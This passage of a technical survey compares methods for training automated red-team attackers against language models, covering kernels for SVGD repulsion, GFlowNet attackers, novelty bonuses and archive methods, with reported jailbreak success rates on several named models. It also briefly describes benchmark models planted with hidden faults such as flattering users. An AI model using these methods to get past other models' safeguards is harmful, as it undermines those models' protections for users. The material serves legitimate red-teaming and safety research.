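w = π_leader(action)/π_follower(action)

to correct for the fact that it would have chosen the action more or less often. If the policies are very different, a few samples get enormous weights and the rest hardly count. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures the loss. Four samples with equal weights count as four, but with weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 they count as only 1.2.

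On a task where a robot hand turns an object, an existing method had an effective sample size of only 2% of the actual number of samples. Shitanda and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep the followers near the leader, which raised this to between 76% and 94%, depending on the penalty's strength. Their full method, which also rewards followers for being distinguishable from one another, raised the final return on this task from 12,882 to 13,762. The gain was much larger on a task with two robot arms, but there was no clear gain on two of the six hand tasks.

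This harm wouldn't affect the SVGD update directly, because each attacker estimates its gradient from its own prompts. It would matter if attackers saved queries by learning from each other's prompts. The weights multiply over tokens, so if one attacker assigns each token of a 50-token prompt a probability 10% higher than another does, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

### Memory and queries

Training a population of full language models takes a lot of memory, usually about 16 bytes per weight. One attacker with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 GB, and ten need over a terabyte. Hedayatian and colleagues avoided this by sharing one model with fixed weights across their five versions and training only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each. An adapter with 40 million weights needs about 0.6 GB. *Many Minds from One Model* (2025) goes further and creates a population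 by drawing random values for some of a single model's bias terms.

Adapters don't reduce the number of queries. Suppose an attacker writes 16 prompts for each of 96 requests in every update. That is 1,536 prompts per update, or about 37,000 over 24 updates. Ten such attackers would need about 370,000 prompts, each with a reply and a judge's score. If the ten attackers split the original 37,000 prompts, each could write only one or two per request in each update, too few for GRPO to compare rewards within a group.

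Sharing gradients could offset some of the noise, since ten similar attackers have ten times as many samples as one. But a red team wants dissimilar attackers, and their gradients may not be much use to each other. For example, an attacker that specialises in French sums would receive gradients that favour long sums.

A fixed budget therefore limits how many attackers are worth using. On the larger and more rugged problems, SVGD-EDA did best with about five to seven agents, and its results got noticeably worse with more than 14. In the humanoid task, going from 32 to 64 policies raised the Vendi score from 6.3 to 7.0 but lowered the average return by 11%.

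### Different weights that write the same prompts

In the original method, repulsion pushes the attackers' weights apart, but a red team needs their prompts to differ. A low-rank adapter changes a model's weight matrix by the product of two smaller matrices, BA. If you double every number in B and halve every number in A, the product stays the same. The adapter's weights have changed a lot, but the model writes every prompt with the same probability as before. Repulsion could therefore keep the weights of ten attackers far apart while all ten write the same kind of prompt, such as long sums.

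Even in SVGD-EDA, where each number has a clear meaning, the distance between two particles can be a poor measure of how much their distributions differ. Log-odds of 5 and 10 are far apart, but they correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, which are practically the same. Log-odds of −0.5 and 0.5 are much closer together, but their probabilities, 0.38 and 0.62, differ much more. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests measuring the distance between distributions instead.

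Weight space also has far more dimensions than the space of prompts. An adapter with 40 million weights has nearly 500 times as many coordinates as a 20-token prompt, so if two adapters differ equally in every coordinate, the push on each one is about 500 times weaker. Both problems are reasons to calculate the kernel from the prompts the attackers write.

### Collapse inside each attacker

Even if repulsion between attackers works perfectly, each attacker can still collapse onto one kind of prompt. The target density depends on an attacker's average reward, which is highest when it writes only its best kind of prompt. SVGD's repulsion doesn't prevent this because it compares attackers with each other, not the prompts within each attacker. A KL penalty inside J(θ) would help keep each attacker's prompts varied.

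This might be acceptable, because ten attackers that each write one kind of prompt cover ten modes if the kinds are all different. How much repulsion could add depends on which modes the attackers would find without it. If there are ten equally likely modes, ten independent attackers find 6.5 of them on average, as in the earlier test with ten bell curves. If 90% of attackers end up writing long sums and 5% end up in each of two other modes, ten independent attackers find 1.8 of the three modes on average. Repulsion could add proportionally more in the second case, but it would also have to overcome a stronger pull toward long sums.

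If the ten attackers are trained from the same model, they will also start by writing the same kinds of prompts, because a new low-rank adapter normally has no effect. A kernel that compares their behaviour then gives no repulsion, just as it gives none between duplicate particles. Random differences in the prompts they sample will separate them, but by then they may already be moving towards the same easy mode.

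A red team can avoid this by assigning the modes itself. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains several attackers without repulsion and gives each one its own share of a list of attack styles. An attacker earns its reward only if its prompt works and matches the requested style. The method periodically reassigns the styles according to which attacker produces each one most often. These assignments keep the attackers apart starting with the first update, but they can't send any attacker to a style that isn't on the list.

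## What should count as two different attacks?

SVGD's repulsion separates particles only by the features its kernel compares. If the kernel mostly compares topics, ten particles can cover ten topics but all use the same trick. If it compares wording, they can end up as ten paraphrases of the same attack. So a red team has to decide which differences matter and choose a kernel that measures them.

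### What makes a similarity score a kernel

A valid kernel is symmetric, and for any points x_i and any numbers c_i it satisfies

Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0

SVGD needs this because the rate at which the KL divergence falls is a sum of the same form. If that sum could be negative, the update could raise the divergence.

Reasonable similarity scores can fail this condition. Suppose a language model rates the similarity of three prompts from 0 to 1: a long sum in digits, a long sum in French words, and a short French number. It might rate the first two at 0.9 because both are long sums, the last two at 0.9 because both are in French, and the first and third at 0. With c = (1, −1, 1), the sum in the condition is 3 − 4 × 0.9 = −0.6, so no valid kernel has these values. A safer method is to turn each prompt into a list of features and compare the features with a kernel known to be valid,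 such as the Gaussian.

The kernel must also be differentiable, because the repulsion term is the kernel's gradient. Han and Liu's gradient-free update doesn't remove this requirement, since it replaces the gradient of the target density but still uses the kernel's.

### Five things a kernel could compare

| What the kernel compares | Is it valid? | Does it have a usable gradient? |
|---|---|---|
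| Token overlap | Yes, if it counts shared tokens or phrases | Not for whole tokens, but yes for token probabilities |
| Sentence embeddings | Yes, with a Gaussian or cosine kernel | Yes, if the embedding model can take the particles as input |
| Failure category | Yes, if it is 1 for the same category and 0 otherwise | No. A classifier's probabilities have one, but it has to pass through the tested model's reply |
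| Strategy | Yes, with labels used in the same way | Not with labels, but yes with the probabilities of a classifier that reads the prompt |
| The tested model's reply | Yes, if you fix the reply to each prompt or average over many | Only with the tested model's weights, and not through sampled tokens |

Token overlap, the usual measure of attack diversity, doesn't reliably show whether two attacks test the same weakness. For example, 99,999,997 + 5 and 88,888,886 + 4 have no digits in common, but both test whether the model loses a carry. "What is 17 + 25?" and "I'd say 41. What is 17 + 25?" share most of their tokens, but only the second tests whether the model agrees with a wrong suggestion. *PersonaTeaming* measures diversity by token overlap, as 1 minus the Self-BLEU score. BLEU also isn't symmetric, so it isn't a valid kernel.

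Sentence embeddings place paraphrases close together, but they mix topic, wording, length and strategy. Wang and colleagues point out that spreading prompts out in embedding space doesn't necessarily produce different attack styles or kinds of harm. Length can also distort the kernel. In Tava's experiment, longer prompts had embeddings that were closer together, so a particle might move away from its neighbours just by becoming shorter. Cosine similarity, which Dia uses to compare experts, can also be negative, in which case SVGD moves a particle against its neighbour's gradient.

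A kernel on failure categories compares what went wrong, such as a wrong sum or a leaked password. It treats ten different ways of getting the same password as duplicates, and it can't distinguish kinds of failure outside its categories. Prompts that haven't yet caused a failure have no category, so the kernel can't spread them out during the search.

Strategy is the closest of the five to an attack mode. It too depends on a list, so the kernel would miss any strategy that nobody has thought of. Two strategies may also exploit the same fault in the tested model, so one fix would stop both. Labels based on the prompt can't show when two strategies share a fault.

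Comparing replies takes the tested model's behaviour into account, but different attacks can produce the same reply. For example, a number written in French and a wrong suggestion could both make the model answer "80". Refusals are a bigger problem. Two prompts that get the same refusal have a feature distance of zero, where the Gaussian kernel produces no repulsion, so prompts that all fail this way would not repel each other.

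An earlier version of *PersonaTeaming* includes a measure meant to isolate what made an attack work: the embedding of a successful prompt minus the embedding of the nearest unsuccessful one. If "What is 17 + 25?" gets a correct answer and "I'd say 41. What is 17 + 25?" gets a wrong one, the difference mostly represents the suggestion. The measure is useful for evaluation but awkward to use in a kernel, because the nearest unsuccessful prompt can change suddenly as a particle moves or as the attacker tries more prompts.

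### Passing the push back to the particle

If ψ(x) is the list of features of particle x, and κ is a kernel on features, the kernel on particles is

k(x, y) = κ(ψ(x), ψ(y))

By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇_x k(x, y) = J(x)ᵀ ∇κ

Here ∇κ is the gradient of κ with respect to the features of x, and the Jacobian J(x) contains the rate at which each feature changes with each coordinate of x. If a coordinate doesn't affect any feature, its rates are all zero and the kernel never pushes x along that coordinate.

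*SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) uses such a kernel for causal discovery, which means working out from data which variables influence which others. The result is a set of arrows between variables, with no loops. Each particle has one number per variable. Sorting the numbers puts the variables in order, and arrows may point only one way along that order, which rules out loops. But (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) give the same order, so pushing these two particles apart would achieve nothing. The kernel therefore compares tables of the arrows that each order allows. Sorting has no gradient, so the kernel uses a smooth approximation of the table, and the chain rule converts the push between tables into a push on the numbers.

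On simulated data with 20 variables, replacing the SVGD particles with a single bell curve lowered the AUROC, which measures how well the method ranks possible arrows, from 81.7% to 73.7%. But it raised the F1 score, which measures how well the predicted arrows match the true ones, from 26.9% to 34.8%. In a separate test where several graphs were equally correct, the method covered about 6% of them with SVGD and 5% without. Zinage didn't try a kernel on the original numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of kernel mattered.

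When SVGD uses a kernel on features, its repulsion term can also make two particles more alike. The term pushes particle i along the kernel's gradient with respect to its neighbour j, so the chain rule uses the feature map's Jacobian at j. For example, if the only feature is ψ(x) = x², and particle i is at −1 and particle j at 2, their features are 1 and 4. The push moves particle i to the left, say to −1.1, which raises its feature to 1.21, closer to particle j's. This problem doesn't arise with an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the particles themselves.

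Nearby particles usually have similar Jacobians, so this mostly affects distant ones. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) uses the Jacobian of the moving particle. In this example, that would push particle i to the right and lower its feature. Particle guidance, described earlier, also differentiates with respect to the sample that moves.

*On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel, 2021) tested several kernels on groups of image classifiers. One kernel measured how similar the networks' weights were, and another measured how similar their outputs were. A mixed method used the weights to set how much the networks shared gradients, and the outputs to push them apart. Variety was measured as the networks' disagreement on unfamiliar images divided by their disagreement on ordinary test images. The ranges below cover two ways of representing the outputs.

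| Kernel | FashionMNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| None, with independent training | 7.57 | 1.53 |
| Weights | 7.42 | 1.48 |
| Outputs | 7.30–7.78 | 1.41–1.46 |
| Mixed | 7.58–7.84 | 1.48–1.54 |

Pushing the networks' weights apart made their behaviour less varied than training them independently. Comparing outputs didn't reliably help either. One version of the mixed method beat independent training on both datasets, but only by about 0.01. D'Angelo and colleagues reason that networks that behave alike should repel each other even when their weights are too different for sharing gradients to help. This could also be true of prompts that apply the same strategy to unrelated topics.

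### Two topics and two strategies

Suppose a red team wants a model to make factual mistakes and has four harmless prompts:

| Topic | Suggest a wrong answer | Ask for a rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | "I think 17 + 25 is 41. Right?" | "Answer in rhyme: what is 17 + 25?" |
| Capitals | "I think Australia's capital is Sydney. Right?" | "Answer in rhyme: what is Australia's capital?" |

The similarities here are invented. Two prompts have a similarity of 0.80 if they share only the topic, 0.30 if they share only the strategy, and 0.24 if they share neither. A particle that starts at the first prompt reduces its similarity to that prompt by 0.70 if it changes only the topic, but by only 0.20 if it changes only the strategy.

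To see what SVGD does with this, give each particle a topic coordinate t, from 0 for sums to 1 for capitals, and a strategy coordinate s, from 0 for a wrong suggestion to 1 for a rhyme. The kernel

exp(−1.204 (Δt)² − 0.223 (Δs)²)

reproduces the four similarities. If two particles near the first prompt differ by 0.1 in both coordinates, the push is 0.237 along the topic and 0.044 along the strategy, before the division by n.

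Suppose that wrong suggestions earn a reward of 0.9 and rhymes 0.6, that the reward changes linearly between them, and that topic has no effect. At β = 1, ignoring the reference model, the attraction pulls each particle back towards wrong suggestions with a strength of about 0.60, far more than the push of 0.044. Nothing opposes the push along the topic, so the particles separate into a sum and a capital, both with a wrong suggestion.

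A kernel that leaves out the topic, such as exp(−5 (Δs)²), would push the strategies apart with a strength of 0.95, enough to overcome the attraction. But the particles could then stay on the same topic, and a red team may want to vary both topic and strategy.

Real embeddings have a similar bias. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity of two attack prompts depends far more on the intent of the request than on the strategy.

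### Separating style from goal

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI made an earlier attempt to deal with this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024). They first collected varied goals for the attacker, then trained it to reach each goal in varied ways.

A language model wrote the goals, either from a few examples or from existing conversations in which people had tried to get unsafe replies. Each goal came with a criterion for success. For instance, the goal of persuading the user to exercise daily had the criterion "urges daily exercise". A second model judged whether the reply met the criterion, and its probability of answering "yes" was the reward. The goals didn't have to work as attacks themselves, because the attacker was trained to turn them into working attacks.

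The attacker saw a goal and an example attack, and in training it made five attempts at each goal. It could see its earlier attempts and whether they had worked. Its reward was a product:

success × closeness to the example × difference from past attempts × brevity

Beutel and colleagues counted closeness only for the first attempt, where it kept attacks on different goals from becoming alike. For later attempts they counted difference, which they calculated as 1 minus the highest cosine similarity to any earlier attempt and then rescaled. They added the brevity term because the attacker could otherwise raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text.

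This differs from SVGD's repulsion in two useful ways. The terms are multiplied, so a new kind of attack gets little reward if it fails, whereas SVGD adds its repulsion whether or not the prompt works. The measure of difference is also part of the reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't need the measure's gradient.

Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks on different goals could still follow the same pattern, such as a request for a satirical article. So they also measured similarity in style alone:

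1. Calculate the embeddings of the example attacks for all the goals in a batch.
2. Find the directions that these embeddings span.
3. Subtract from each new attack's embedding its part along those directions.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of what remains.

Steps 2 and 3 are a linear projection, so the result is still a valid kernel, and its gradient exists wherever the embedding's does. The separation is imperfect because the example attacks have their own style, which the projection also removes. With as many linearly independent examples as the embedding has dimensions, the projection would remove the entire embedding.

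Beutel and colleagues attacked GPT-4 Turbo with models about the size of GPT-3.5. In the test on unsafe replies, they gave each attacker ten attempts at each of 654 new goals and trained three versions of each attacker that needed training. A higher diversity score means more variety.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
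| Rewarded for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Also penalised for repeating recent attacks | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| With goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Also rewarded for overall difference from past attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Rewarded for difference in style instead | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The attackers in the last two rows each did better on the measure used in their own reward. The gap in overall diversity is too small to mean much, given the variation between versions. The gap in style diversity is larger. A similar gap appeared in a second test on prompt injection, where the style reward raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 while success fell from 42% to 35%.

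The success rates in the table have a serious weakness, because they count any reply that a general moderation classifier flagged, whatever the goal was. Judged by the specific criteria, the two attackers in the last rows succeeded only 3% of the time, and the one with goals and examples 15%. They had mostly learned to ignore their goals. The attacker penalised for repetition also wrote prompts that looked fairly uniform to people, even though it scored higher than the attacker rewarded for success alone. Beutel and colleagues conclude that the field needs better measures of diversity. They also report that results varied widely between training runs and were sensitive to the details of the reward.

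### A fair test of SVGD

A test of whether SVGD's repulsion prevents collapse would compare at least four versions:

| Version | Gradient each particle follows | Repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent restarts | Its own | No |
| Gradient sharing alone | The kernel-weighted average | No |
| Repulsion alone | Its own | Yes |
| Full SVGD | The kernel-weighted average | Yes |

The first two columns of the update are easy to separate because, as *STL-SVPIO* (2026) notes, each particle follows its own gradient once the kernel is removed from the attraction term. But that gradient then has a weight of 1 instead of 1/n, which changes both the particle's speed and the relative strength of the repulsion. Each version therefore needs its own step size and, if it uses repulsion, its own repulsion strength, chosen with the same amount of tuning. All four versions should start from the same prompts.

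Each version should also get the same number of queries to the tested model, including those spent on tuning, estimating gradients and calculating a kernel on replies. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend resending the same request as another baseline. In their test on Llama 2 7B, described earlier, resending beat most of the published attacks they looked at, which had success rates below 60%, though the judges differed. They also warn that a judge can make different errors on different attack methods. For example, nonsense text in a prompt can lead to a confused reply that the judge counts as harmful. Repulsion might produce more nonsense, so people should check a sample of replies from each version.

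The diversity score must not measure what the kernel already spreads out. If SVGD uses an embedding kernel, a measure such as Tava's Attack Diversity Retention unfairly favours it. He and colleagues sort successful attacks into categories and use two measures. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two randomly chosen successes belong to different categories. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the successes are spread, from 0 when they all fall in one category to 1 when every category has an equal share.

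| Successes in five categories | Gini–Simpson index | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The two measures disagree about which attacker is more diverse, so it helps to report both. Neither would be an independent test of a method whose kernel uses the same categories, because the average of that kernel over random pairs is 1 minus the Gini–Simpson index. The same caution applies to methods that keep an archive of attacks sorted by category.

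Counting missed modes requires knowing which modes exist. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and had an AI agent look for the fault. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and 30.9% using summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program. These averages don't show that it found different faults with each tool. With Petri, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, compared with 60 using chat.

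Each AuditBench model has only one planted fault, so these models can't be used to test whether an attacker keeps finding one fault and misses others in the same model. Testing that requires a model with perhaps ten faults, some much easier to trigger than others. The faults should also combine topics and strategies in different ways, like the four prompts above, to show whether the kernel makes attacks differ in topic, strategy or both.

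Researchers must check that a model has a fault before they count that fault as missed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with criteria set in advance, and only seven passed. Each model had to show its fault on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did.

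The test would also need many runs. If ten planted faults are equally easy to find, the number that ten independent particles find has a standard deviation of about 1. If SVGD's results vary by a similar amount, about 16 runs of each version are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one fault.

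## How far do other methods prevent collapse?

SVGD would have to outperform existing methods for preventing collapse. The closest alternative is the generative flow network (GFlowNet), which can target the same density but trains a single attacker to sample from it.

### The trajectory-balance loss

A GFlowNet learns to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. For prompts, the score R(x) can be the right-hand side of the reward-tilted density, p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β), before dividing by Z. The attacker's probability π(x) should then equal R(x)/Z. Taking logarithms gives

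log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) = 0

for every prompt x. Training minimises the square of the left side:

L(x) = (log Z_θ + log π(x) − log R(x))²

This is the trajectory-balance loss, where the trajectory is the sequence of tokens in the prompt. Z_θ is a single adjustable number used in place of the unknown Z. If the loss is zero for every prompt, π is proportional to R, and Z_θ equals Z because probabilities add up to 1.

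Suppose there are only three possible prompts: a long sum, a French sum and a suggested answer. Their scores are 4, 3 and 3, so Z is 10. An attacker that has started to collapse writes them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. With Z_θ = 10, the expression inside the brackets is log(10 × 0.8/4) = 0.69 for the long sum and log(10 × 0.1/3) = −1.10 for each of the other two. The update therefore makes the long sum less likely and the others more likely, even though the long sum has the highest score.

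This loss uses only the value of R, so unlike SVGD it doesn't need gradients through the judge or the tested model. It also has no kernel. The attacker's output spreads out because the loss lowers the probability of any prompt that comes up too often. The trained attacker can generate any number of prompts, while SVGD ends with n particles.

On the attacker's own fresh prompts, the average gradient of the loss is

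2 E[(log π(x) − log R(x)) ∇log π(x)] = 2 ∇KL(π‖p)

where p is the target density. The Z_θ term drops out because the average of ∇log π(x) is zero. Apart from a constant factor, an attacker with a KL penalty follows the same gradient, so a GFlowNet trained only on its own fresh prompts has no advantage over penalised reinforcement learning. Its advantage is that the loss should be zero for every prompt, no matter where the prompt came from. The attacker can therefore also learn from old prompts, or from prompts written with a more random sampling setting.

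It can still miss a mode that never appears in its training prompts. In the example, an attacker that writes only long sums and French sums, in proportions of 4 to 3, has zero loss on everything it writes if Z_θ is 7. SVGD can fail similarly, with its particles settling while they miss half of the density.

### Two stages of training

Lee and colleagues trained attackers with this loss, using the average logarithm of the judge's harm probability as the reward. About half of the training prompts came from the attacker and half from a buffer of earlier prompts. The attackers produced varied and successful attacks on models with little safety training, but their success dropped sharply on models with more safety training, probably because few prompts received any reward.

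They therefore added a second stage. It collects every prompt from the first stage that passes thresholds for both harm and naturalness, then goes back to the original attacker and trains it to imitate them all equally. The table shows success rates for attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google, then tried on two models from Meta. REINFORCE is the simple policy gradient described earlier, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a more stable one.

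| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% |

REINFORCE collapsed to nearly identical prompts, which worked on Gemma-2b-it but not on either of the other two models. The full GFlowNet method had a somewhat lower success rate on Gemma-2b-it but found many attacks that also worked on other models.

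When the tested model was Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second only two. The second stage also made the choice of β less important. With the first stage alone, Lee and colleagues got either high success with little variety or the reverse, depending on β. After the second stage, attackers trained at different values of β produced attacks that were both successful and varied.

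But the second stage no longer targets the reward-tilted density. A mode's share depends on how many of its prompts the first stage found, so if the first stage found 1,000 long sums and ten French sums, the final attacker will write mostly long sums. It will probably also miss any modes that the first stage missed.

### Removing Z from the loss

A bad estimate of Z can make training unstable. If Z_θ is 1 instead of 10 in the example above, the expression in the brackets becomes −1.61 for the long sum and −3.40 for the others. Each update now raises the probability of whichever prompt it uses, even the long sum, which is already too common. These extra increases cancel on average over fresh prompts and only add noise, but they don't cancel over prompts from a buffer, so the attacker can drift towards whatever the buffer contains.

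Kwon and colleagues remove Z by comparing two prompts at a time:

L(x₁, x₂) = (log[π(x₁)/π(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

For the long sum and the French sum, the expression in the brackets is log 8 − log(4/3) = 1.79, so the update moves probability from the long sum to the French sum without estimating Z. For two independent prompts from the attacker, the average loss is twice the variance of log π(x) − log R(x). This average is zero only when the difference is the same for every prompt the attacker can write, which again means that π equals R/Z.

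The proof assumes that the attacker gives every prompt a nonzero probability. Language models normally do, but a prompt with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ will never be sampled in training, so the new loss doesn't solve missing modes.

The full method, Stable-GFlowNet, also skips pairs of prompts whose rewards are so similar that the difference may be noise. It replaces p_ref with a fluency filter, which sets the reward to zero if a prompt's least likely tokens are too unlikely on average. All prompts that pass the filter count as equally natural, so an unusual but grammatical prompt is no longer heavily penalized.

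Kwon and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They sampled 1,024 prompts from each attacker, grouped the successful ones by the similarity of their embeddings, and counted each group as one unique attack.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

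Replacing p_ref with the fluency filter, which changes the target density, contributed more to this gain than removing Z, which improves the sampler. In a separate test that added the parts one at a time, removing Z while keeping p_ref raised the number of unique attacks only from 14 to 20, while replacing p_ref and keeping Z raised it from 14 to 67. Making both changes raised it to 108, and also skipping the noisy pairs raised it to 121. With neither p_ref nor the filter, the attackers got stuck on gibberish and found no successful attacks under either loss.

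The advantage was also smaller on models the attacker hadn't trained against. On Gemma3-4B, Stable-GFlowNet found 35 unique attacks, compared with 31 for the best competing method. And the 134 groups could be a few strategies applied to many topics.

### Training the tested model between rounds

GFlowNet attackers can still settle on an easy kind of attack. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) shows example prompts from a GFlowNet attacker that all belong to one hazard category, privacy.

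Their remedy is to change the tested model during the search:

1. Train a GFlowNet attacker for a fixed number of steps, and save the prompts that work.
2. Have the tested model write a refusal to each saved prompt, and train it on these refusals.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty its buffer.
4. Repeat, usually for five rounds in total.
5. Train a final attacker to imitate the saved prompts from all the rounds.

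In the arithmetic example, suppose the first attacker finds only long sums and training then cuts their reward from 0.95 to 0.05. At β = 0.1, the reward-tilted density of the long sums falls by a factor of about 8,000. Nearly all the probability of successful attacks is now on French sums and suggested answers, so the next attacker is less likely to write long sums.

This acts like repulsion from past attacks, but nobody has to choose a kernel. It also repels the search from any other prompt that the tested model learns to refuse as a result. Two attacks therefore count as similar if the same training stops both, which is close to what a developer wants to know.

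The method found attacks in 6 of the judge's 11 hazard categories, while the examples from each of the other reinforcement-learning attackers fell into a single category. Some of the 6 may appear only because the judge applies its categories too broadly. For example, it classified a question about the standard treatment for tetanus as a request for specialised advice.

To compare the attacks as training data, Yun and colleagues trained a separate copy of the tested model for each attacker to refuse 1,024 of that attacker's prompts. They then attacked each copy with prompts from six sources. Across four tested models, the defence rate, the share of attacks that fail, averaged 99.71% after training on prompts from Active Attacks and 91.00% after training on GFlowNet prompts.

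These averages understate the difference because two of the six sources are simple baselines whose attacks failed about 98% of the time even before safety training. Without them, the averages are about 99.7% and 87%.

Yun and colleagues also report two cross-attack rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

| Attacks from | Model trained to refuse attacks from | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Active Attacks | GFlowNet | 31.28% |
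| GFlowNet | Active Attacks | 0.07% |

Active Attacks describes this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. But the two rates involve different attackers and different defended models, so 0.07% is not a baseline for 31.28%. The rates do show that training on Active Attacks prompts blocked nearly all of the GFlowNet prompts, while training on GFlowNet prompts left large gaps against Active Attacks. The 31.28% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Across all four tested models, the average success rate is 28.14% for Active Attacks prompts and 0.24% for GFlowNet prompts.

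The method added only 6% to the training time and used the same number of queries as the other reinforcement-learning attackers. It had little effect on the tested model's scores on six general benchmarks, though none of these measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Active Attacks suits developers who plan to train the model anyway, since it needs the tested model's weights, or at least permission to fine-tune it. It is less suited to measuring a fixed model, because later attackers search for weaknesses in an altered model and their prompts must then be tried on the original. The final attackers succeeded 89% of the time on the four original models, compared with 97% for the GFlowNet attackers.

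A harder problem is that the training may also fix failures it doesn't target. If learning to handle long sums also fixed the model's errors on the French sums, no later attacker would find those errors, even though the original model still makes them.

### Rewards for novelty

A simpler way to discourage repetition is to give the attacker a bonus for prompts that differ from its earlier ones. Hong and colleagues introduced this in 2024 as curiosity-driven red-teaming. They add several terms to the judge's score, including one that rewards new word sequences and one that rewards embeddings that differ from those of past prompts. The embedding term is the negative of the average cosine similarity to all past prompts.

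Zhao and colleagues point out that this average becomes less useful as the history grows. If all embeddings have length 1, the average similarity of a new prompt x to N past prompts is

(1/N) Σ_j φ(x) · φ(x_j) = φ(x) · m

where φ(x) is the embedding of x and m is the average embedding of the past prompts. The bonus is therefore highest for prompts that point away from m, and m hardly moves once N is large. Suppose the history has 10,000 prompts, all at right angles to a new one. After the attacker has repeated the new prompt 100 times, its average similarity to the history is still only 100/10,100, or about 0.01. The attacker can keep repeating it and still collect nearly the whole bonus.

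Zhao and colleagues' own method, DiveR-CT, compares each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. In the same example, the average similarity reaches 1 after 16 copies, which reduces the bonus to its minimum. SVGD's Gaussian kernel, by contrast, does not push exact duplicates apart.

DiveR-CT also stops rewarding harm once the attacker reaches a target average harm score. It multiplies the harm score by a weight that rises while the average is below the target and falls while the average is above it. The attacker then gets no extra reward for using a mode that works 95% of the time instead of one that works 90%, as long as the average stays high enough.

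Zhao and colleagues tested the method mainly on an instruction-following version of GPT-2, a very small and old model. The Vendi score below measures variety in the embeddings, on a different scale from the one used earlier for groups of policies.

| Method | Attack success rate | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for harm alone | 88.5% | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.110 |
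| Curiosity-driven, less weight on harm | 69.2% | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.123 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT produced more varied attacks at similar success rates. But lowering its target from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced the success rate by 38 percentage points and raised the Vendi score only from 0.110 to 0.128.

The evidence for using nearest neighbours is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues added them to the curiosity-driven method, its Vendi score rose from 0.083 to 0.102 at a slightly higher success rate. But when they replaced nearest neighbours with the whole history in DiveR-CT, the score fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, which is less than the variation between runs.

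Novelty bonuses can also dominate the reward when successful attacks are rare. Hong and colleagues add the bonus to the harm score, so an attacker that never succeeds can still increase its reward by writing increasingly unusual attacks. This may be why the version of their method that Lee and colleagues tested found no working attacks on Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat. DiveR-CT handles this better because it raises the weight on harm when success is low. Beutel and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the scores for success and difference instead of adding them.

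Even a well-tuned bonus has no fixed target density. The bonus for a prompt shrinks each time the attacker repeats it, so the best strategy keeps changing. This can push the attacker into new regions, though these may differ only in topic.

### Archives with one prompt per category

An archive prevents repetition across categories by giving each category its own place. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming*, use a grid with ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. In each round:

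1. The program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt, first for the new risk category and then for the new style.
3. If the new prompt is different enough from the old one, the tested model replies to it.
4. A judge compares this reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt with the more harmful reply stays in the cell.

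A long sum competes only with other prompts in its own cell, so however well it works, it can't replace a French sum. The program needs no gradients and doesn't train an attacker. It can also reuse an idea from one cell in another. When Samvelyan and colleagues stopped this reuse, either by writing every prompt from scratch or by rewriting prompts only within their own cells, the success rate fell.

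After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked on two models with weaker safeguards. These rates cover only the prompts that survived in the grid, so they aren't comparable with the success rate of a trained attacker's output.

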